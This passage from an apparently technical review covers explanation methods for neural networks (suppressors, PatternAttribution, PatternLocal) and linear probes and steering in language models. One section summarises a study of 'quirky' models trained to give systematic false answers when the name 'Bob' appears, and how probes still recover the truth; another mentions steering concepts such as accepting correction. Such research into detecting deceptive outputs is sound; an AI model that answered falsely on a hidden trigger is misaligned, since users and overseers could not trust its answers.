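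A second experiment tested whole heat maps. The researchers divided each of the 50,000 images into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches from highest to lowest total attribution. In that order, they replaced up to 100 patches, about a sixth of the image, each with its own average colour. With a good map, the network's confidence in its original answer should fall quickly. The two-component estimator produced the fastest fall by a large margin. The linear estimator, which had done well on $\rho$, did worse than the identity and the filter, and beat only a random order.

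The two measures give different results because they test different things. $\rho$ is computed for one neuron at a time, and many estimators can score well on it. The identity estimator does so trivially because it leaves no remainder from which to predict anything. The linear estimator's remainder has, by construction, no covariance with the weighted sum on the data used to fit it. A high $\rho$ is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good signal estimate, and small errors in single neurons can add up over 16 layers.

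The degradation test covers the whole network, but a map can score well by highlighting anything the network relies on, including suppressors. Wilming and colleagues calculated that, in their two-channel Gaussian problem, removing the suppressor from the best decoder increases its squared error whenever the noise in the two channels is correlated. So the test shows that PatternAttribution found patches that mattered to VGG-16, but it can't show that the method left out suppressors.

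### Benchmarks with known suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* tested this directly. Its artificial images had the same layout of signal and distractor as the simulation by Haufe and colleagues. The researchers trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation method by its AUC for distinguishing pixels that contained signal from pixels that did not.

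With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The Haufe pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect AUC of 1, as did FIRM, a method that measures how much a model's average output varies with a feature. LRP and SHAP did moderately well. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at around 0.6, little better than chance. LRP and the shuffling methods even gave the upper right corner, which contained only distractor, more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

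In their later analysis, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what many of these methods do in the two-channel problem:

| Method | What it measures | Nonzero score for the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a baseline input to the actual one | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted around one input | Yes |
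| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling a feature's values | Yes |
| SHAP | A feature's average contribution when added to subsets of the others | Yes |
| Haufe pattern | Covariance of a feature with the output | No |
| FIRM | Variation of the average output with a feature | No |
| PatternAttribution | Weight times pattern | No |

The three methods that pass use the covariances or averages of the training data, while most of the others use only the model and the input.

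However, these results are weak evidence about deep networks. The benchmark used a network with a single layer, for which PatternNet is just the Haufe transformation. It also counted a pixel as important if it was statistically related to the class, which is what a pattern measures. The researchers noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for every image. This is inevitable in a linear model, which has no ReLUs to switch on and off, so the input can change only the map's overall scale and sign.

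### Whether the map depends on the whole network

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious problem in deep networks. They replaced the weights of VGG-16 with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards. This changes the network's predictions, so an explanation of those predictions should change too. PatternAttribution's map hardly changed, except that its sign flipped. Most other methods that alter the backward pass failed in the same way, including Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP. Only DeepLIFT passed, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image.

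The cause is the long chain of matrix multiplications in the backward pass, one for each layer. If one direction dominates the product of these matrices, the result points the same way whatever vector went in, and the last layers can only change its size and sign.

The pattern formula makes this collapse more likely. It multiplies each neuron's weights by the covariance matrix of its inputs. Repeating this multiplication is called power iteration, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. Even one multiplication pulls the patterns of different neurons towards that direction. To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random vectors back from the final layer on 200 images. With PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the cosine similarity between the two results reached at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions.

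Sixt and colleagues allow that converging to a single signal direction might even be desirable for PatternNet. That seems generous for a network with many classes, since the signal for a cat should differ from the signal for a dog. They have not proved that the collapse must happen for PatternAttribution, because the multiplication by $w$ complicates the mathematics, and their measurements used only one set of patterns.

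This result is compatible with PatternAttribution's success in the degradation test. ImageNet photographs mostly show one kind of object, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so a map that highlights the object will mark the important patches whichever class it is supposed to explain. The problem would show up in a photograph of a cat next to a dog.

PatternAttribution passes the linear test of Kindermans and colleagues, but its output depends little on the last layers of the network. The gradient depends on every layer, even though it fails the linear test. A method that is correct for a linear model can therefore still fail when it chains many linear models together. A pattern computed for a linear probe on a single layer avoids this problem because it involves no chain.

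### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, avoid the chain by treating the network as a single function. Their method, PatternLocal, explains the output for one input $x_\star$ in four steps:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by grouping pixels into larger regions called superpixels. Call the simplified features $h(x)$.
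2. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near $x_\star$, usually with LIME. This gives a filter $w$.
3. Apply the filter to the training examples to get $\tilde{y} = w^\top h(x)$, and give examples near $x_\star$ more weight.
4. Regress the features on $\tilde{y}$, with a penalty $\lambda$ to keep the result stable.

With a squared penalty, the result is the single-output Haufe formula in a local version, with a small addition in the denominator:

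$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\star(h(x), \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_\star(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The star means that nearby examples count for more.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and a class that depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the product $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its linear approximation near any one input has weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3 = w_2 - w_1$, so the weight on the suppressor $x_3$ is usually nonzero. The covariance of $x_3$ with the approximation is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is zero, so PatternLocal gives $x_3$ no importance.

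Their calculation uses the covariances of the full dataset, but weighting the examples changes those covariances. If only examples very close to $x_\star$ count, they spread about equally in all directions, and the pattern reverts to the weights of the linear model. The neighbourhood must be small enough for a linear model to fit and large enough to show how the features vary together.

They tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of 40,000 artificial images per task in which the class depends on simple block shapes. It clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated in uncorrelated noise. When they moved in correlated noise, it still beat the other explanation methods but did no better than two edge detectors, which do not use the network. The paper also reports that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses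 on this benchmark.

The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the distance between each map and the true lesions, both for the whole map and for only the scores above 0.9, and the share of those high scores that fell outside the lesions. Lower values are better on all three measures.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, high scores | Share outside, high scores |
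|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.54 |

PatternLocal improved on LIME, the method it corrects, but did worse than integrated gradients when the whole map was evaluated. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to evaluate only the highest importance scores, since people look mainly at the brightest regions. Even in those regions, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, partly because superpixels do not follow the lesions' edges. Integrated gradients placed less importance outside the lesions, though its results varied greatly from scan to scan.

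The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on images with known answers, which a user with real data would not have. PatternLocal requires training images that line up with one another, such as brain scans rather than ordinary photographs.

### Do suppressors deserve importance?

All these benchmarks treat giving importance to a suppressor as an error. One objection is that the model does use the suppressor, so a method that ignores it hides part of how the model works. If the sensor for channel 2 breaks, the decoder $x_1 - x_2$ will give the wrong output, and an engineer looking for the fault would want to know that channel 2 affects the output.

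*Scrutinizing XAI* accepts that such information can help with debugging but argues that it is insufficient without knowledge of the data. In the two-channel example, a real change in the distractor affects both channels and leaves the output unchanged, whereas changing one recorded number while holding the other fixed changes the output. Whether the model "uses" the distractor therefore depends on which kind of change is meant. Haufe and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of every feature the model uses, while a doctor or a regulator needs to know something else.

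*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction between two versions of Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP approximates. The version that breaks the correlations between features was better for finding changes that alter a model's prediction, while the one that preserves them recovered more of the truly relevant features from a sparse model.

Suppressors still remain when Shapley values account for the correlations. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. Carbohydrates raise glucose but, in the example, have no connection with diabetes. For a given glucose reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it could explain the reading. Shapley values that account for the correlations therefore give breakfast a negative score, which someone could misread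 as a protective effect.

A pattern scores each feature separately, so it gives breakfast a score of zero. But Martin and Haufe object that scoring features separately also misses those that matter only in combination. In the three-feature example for PatternLocal, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is related to the class on its own, although together with $x_3$ they determine it completely. Their solution calculates what would happen if one set the other features by intervention, which requires knowing the causal structure of the data.

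The distinction matters in practice for watermarks in images, which a network might use as a shortcut to the class or only to cancel noise (*Feature salience*, 2026). A shortcut can fail on new images, while "correcting" a network that only cancels noise may needlessly make it worse. According to the paper, attribution scores alone do not distinguish the two cases.

In a linear model, the weight and the pattern together can distinguish a shortcut from a pure suppressor, as in the rules of Weichwald and colleagues, because a shortcut has a nonzero pattern and a pure suppressor does not. A legitimate feature also has a nonzero pattern, so telling it apart from a shortcut takes knowledge of the data. PatternAttribution multiplies the weight by the pattern, so it gives zero both to a pure suppressor that the model relies on and to a signal whose weight is zero. For debugging, it is better to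 look at the weight and the pattern separately.

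## Linear probes: reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe is a linear decoder trained on the internal activations of a neural network. In a language model, these are usually hidden states, vectors of several thousand numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher collects hidden states from texts with a concept and texts without it, such as true and false answers, and trains the probe to tell them apart. The mathematics is the same as for electrode recordings, with the entries of the hidden state as the channels.

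Researchers use the probe's weights in three ways. They detect the concept in new text by computing the weighted sum. They describe the concept by treating the weight vector as the concept's direction inside the network, and may then test whether the network's output is sensitive to that direction. They steer the model by adding the vector to the hidden state as the model runs, hoping to get more of the concept in the output.

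As with brain decoders, the filter is the right tool for detecting a concept, and the pattern is the right tool for describing where it appears. Which one to use for steering is less clear. In the two-channel example $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$, suppose the later layers compute the signal as $x_1 - x_2$ and the distractor as $x_2$. Adding the pattern $(1, 0)$ raises the computed signal by 1 and leaves the computed distractor unchanged, as a real increase in the signal would. Adding the filter $(1, -1)$ raises the computed signal by 2 but also lowers the computed distractor by 1. This argument depends on an assumption about the later layers, so it needs an experimental test.

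### Concept directions in image networks

Researchers who study image networks call a concept's direction a concept activation vector. They usually take it from the weights of a linear support vector machine. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a pattern instead:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of activations at one layer and $t$ is the concept label. The formula uses the label instead of a decoder's output, so with two labels it gives a vector along the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

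They controlled where the concept appeared so that they could compare both kinds of vector with a known answer. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part, and chose all other parts at random. The true direction for each image was the change in its activations when they added or removed the concept.

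In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights were. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison of directions favours the pattern somewhat, because averaging the true directions of many images also gives a mean difference. The result is still useful because many applications depend on how activations change when the concept is added.

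One such application is TCAV, a test of whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept. For each image with the concept, it takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the concept's direction. The score is the share of images with a positive dot product, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. In a two-dimensional example with a classifier that ignored the concept, the sensitivity computed from the pattern was correctly zero, while the one computed from the weights depended on the direction of the distractor.

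The bird classifiers had to use the part that defined each class, so their scores should have been far from 0.5. The pattern gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three network architectures, but the weights did so only in ResNet18.

Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to correct networks that had learned a shortcut. They trained each network further while penalizing its output's sensitivity to changes along the shortcut's direction. In VGG16, the timestamp received 62% of the importance in LRP heat maps before correction. Correction with weights from four kinds of linear model reduced this share to 54–60%, and correction with the pattern reduced it to 26%. For sticking plasters, a real shortcut in the skin photographs, the share fell from 51% to 43–50% with the weights and to 31% with the pattern.

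LRP can give importance to distractors, so accuracy is a better measure of success. When every test image had a timestamp, correcting ResNet18 with the pattern raised its accuracy from 54% to 73%, while correcting with the weights raised it to at most 60%. However, correcting with the pattern lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, so the penalized direction probably included features that the network needed. Pahde and colleagues recommend choosing the vector according to the task, and suggest that weights may be better for detecting a concept.

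### How far apart weights and patterns are in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angle between the two vectors. They studied models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. They inserted the hidden state at each token of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. They trained 150 probes to predict this label, one for each combination of 25 reasoning tasks, two models and three layers per model.

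They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. To measure stability, they compared the two least similar of the five versions. The table gives median cosine similarities.

| Vectors compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Two versions of the pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
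| Two versions of the weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The weights were typically 73 to 77 degrees from the pattern, compared with 63 degrees in the worked two-channel example, so they were a very poor estimate of the direction in which recovering and failed states differ. The near-perfect match between the pattern and the mean difference was expected, but it shows that the equivalence holds well for penalized logistic regression on real hidden states. The stability figures probably overstate the stability of both vectors somewhat, because any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions.

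The angle between the weights and the pattern also depends on the units of the channels. Multiplying a channel's values by 1,000 multiplies its pattern entry by 1,000 and divides the weight needed to extract the same output by 1,000. The cosine between weights and pattern therefore describes the hidden state in its original coordinates, and rescaling individual channels can change it.

### Detecting a concept with the mean difference

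If the filter is built for detection, the mean difference should detect concepts less well. In some tests it does just as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples for each concept. The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the trained probe 0.940, which was not a significant difference. (AUROC is another name for AUC.)

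These concepts were fairly easy to detect. A classifier that only counted words, without using the language model's activations, reached 0.914. A probe may gain little from cancelling distractors when the signal is that strong, and it must still estimate thousands of weights from few examples.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes still work when a model gives false answers. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted probes on easy questions with truthful answers and applied them to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Mean-difference probes recovered 69% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful performance, logistic regression 68% and LDA 60%.

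LDA may have scored lower because a filter cancels the distractors in its training data, and different distractors may matter in a new context. But logistic regression also adjusts for distractors and did as well as the mean difference, so these averages only weakly support that explanation.

### Varying the direction between filter and pattern

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering along a continuous range of directions. They used the formula

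$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two classes. A small $\lambda$ adjusts strongly for noise, as LDA does, while a very large one leaves just the mean difference. They expressed $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry of the hidden state, so that they could compare models with very different activation sizes.

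The experiments covered truthfulness, using questions that often attract false answers, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of a positive word over a negative one after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

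A longer push usually has a larger effect, so comparing directions at one arbitrary strength could be misleading. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by the same average amount on 200 unrelated sentences. This controls for general disruption, although directions that disrupt unrelated sentences equally may not disrupt the task equally.

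Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 across the six combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest at much larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference.

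The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detection directions were, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model towards true answers.

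Most of this result follows from geometry. If only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour, the directions best for detection should have a weaker effect. Their cosine with $\Delta\mu$ was only 0.25–0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3–1.5 times as long as a push along $\Delta\mu$. This prediction matched the shape of the measured steering curves, with correlations of 0.91–1.00.

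Sentiment seemed to be an exception. The best direction for detection steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. But the researchers had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. They then repeated the experiment, using the steering prompt both to compute the directions and to steer. The table gives steering effects as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

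| Model | $\lambda = \tau$, different texts | $\lambda = \tau$, same texts | Best intermediate, different texts | Best intermediate, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matching texts, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ was much less effective for steering, and an intermediate direction kept its advantage only in Qwen. Most of the exception therefore came from computing the mean difference on one kind of text and using it on another. A mean difference describes the contrast between two particular sets of texts, including any differences besides the concept.

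The separation was also weak for a third concept, whether the model lacked a correct answer to a factual question. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe's direction made the model say "I don't know" about as often as steering with the mean difference did. The finding that detection and steering work best with different directions is well supported for truthfulness and sentiment, but the best steering direction still has to be found by experiment.

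The same study shows that filters and patterns also convert differently from one model to another. If a matrix $M$ converts model A's hidden states into model B's, it also converts a steering direction $\delta$ into $M\delta$. A probe must give corresponding states the same score, so converting it from A to B requires the transpose of the matrix that converts B's states into A's. After conversion, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the mean difference kept 44–93% of its steering effect. Some of the loss may come from the conversion, which was less accurate on the concept texts than on the neutral text used to fit it.

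### Whether the pattern is the direction the model uses

These results might suggest that the pattern is the direction the model itself uses to represent the concept. That does not follow. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state $h$ changes a measured behaviour $B$ by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx g^\top\delta, \qquad g = \frac{\partial B}{\partial h}$$

The gradient $g$ depends on what the later layers do with the hidden state, while the pattern $a$ depends on how hidden states vary across texts. The theorem behind the pattern does not constrain $g$, so $g^\top a$ can be positive, zero or negative. As with the age decoders, two networks could have the same pattern at one layer but use that layer's activations differently.

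Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found cases in which the effect is negative. They computed a mean difference for the output of each attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between tokens. They tested three models on five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, preference for short-term rewards, and willingness to accept correction. For every concept in every model, they found heads where the mean difference detected the concept well but adding it made the model express the concept less.

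For wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, one such direction had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's score for the concept fell steadily as the push along that direction grew stronger. Torop and colleagues searched for the clearest examples, so their count does not show how common such directions are. But one strong example is enough to show that a direction can be a good pattern for a concept without promoting it.

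Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the sign without generating text. They steered one head and used later heads' own mean differences to measure whether those heads' outputs moved towards the concept or away from it. The sign of the average movement correctly distinguished ordinary from inverted directions in 81% of 90 cases. They then took an existing method that steers many heads at once and reversed the sign for heads with a negative average. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

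Even with the right sign, the mean difference may be far from the best direction. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate steered answers from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score penalized weakness in any of the three. The mean difference, which is the pattern-like vector, scored 0.239, and the probe's weights scored 0.098. Both were poor ways to control these models. A vector trained for both detection and steering scored 0.543, although it was no better at detection, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

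A single direction for a whole task can also fail where a separate direction for each question works. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question by subtracting half the mean of its failed states from the mean of its recovering states. Rotating the model's hidden state to this direction before it answered raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Labeling the states required the correct answers, so this is not a practical way to answer new questions. When they averaged the directions over each task, accuracy was only 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. The difference between recovering and failed states was consistent enough to decode, but moving along a similar average direction did not help the models solve the task.

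A forward model treats activations as the output, but in steering the researcher sets them, so the output to predict is the resulting behaviour. The only way to learn whether changing activations along a direction controls that behaviour is to measure it.

### Reporting a probe

A useful report on a probe would cover the following steps:

1. Describe the texts, the labels, the layer and the token position. Use the same kind of text for fitting and steering where possible.
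2. Give the accuracy of the weights on new data, and keep all hidden states from one question or document on the same side of the split. Check for simpler cues too. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, tested whether their probes were only picking up a state's position in the reasoning.
3. Compute the pattern with the single-output Haufe formula. If the probe used standardized entries, first divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation so that the weights apply to the original hidden state.
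4. Report the cosine of the pattern with the mean difference and with the weights, and show how much each vector changes when the training data change. A large gap between the pattern and the mean difference is a reason to check the penalty and the fit.
5. Before claiming that a direction controls behaviour, steer with it in both directions and at several strengths. Compare it with the mean difference and a random direction at the same side effect, and report cases where the behaviour moves the wrong way.
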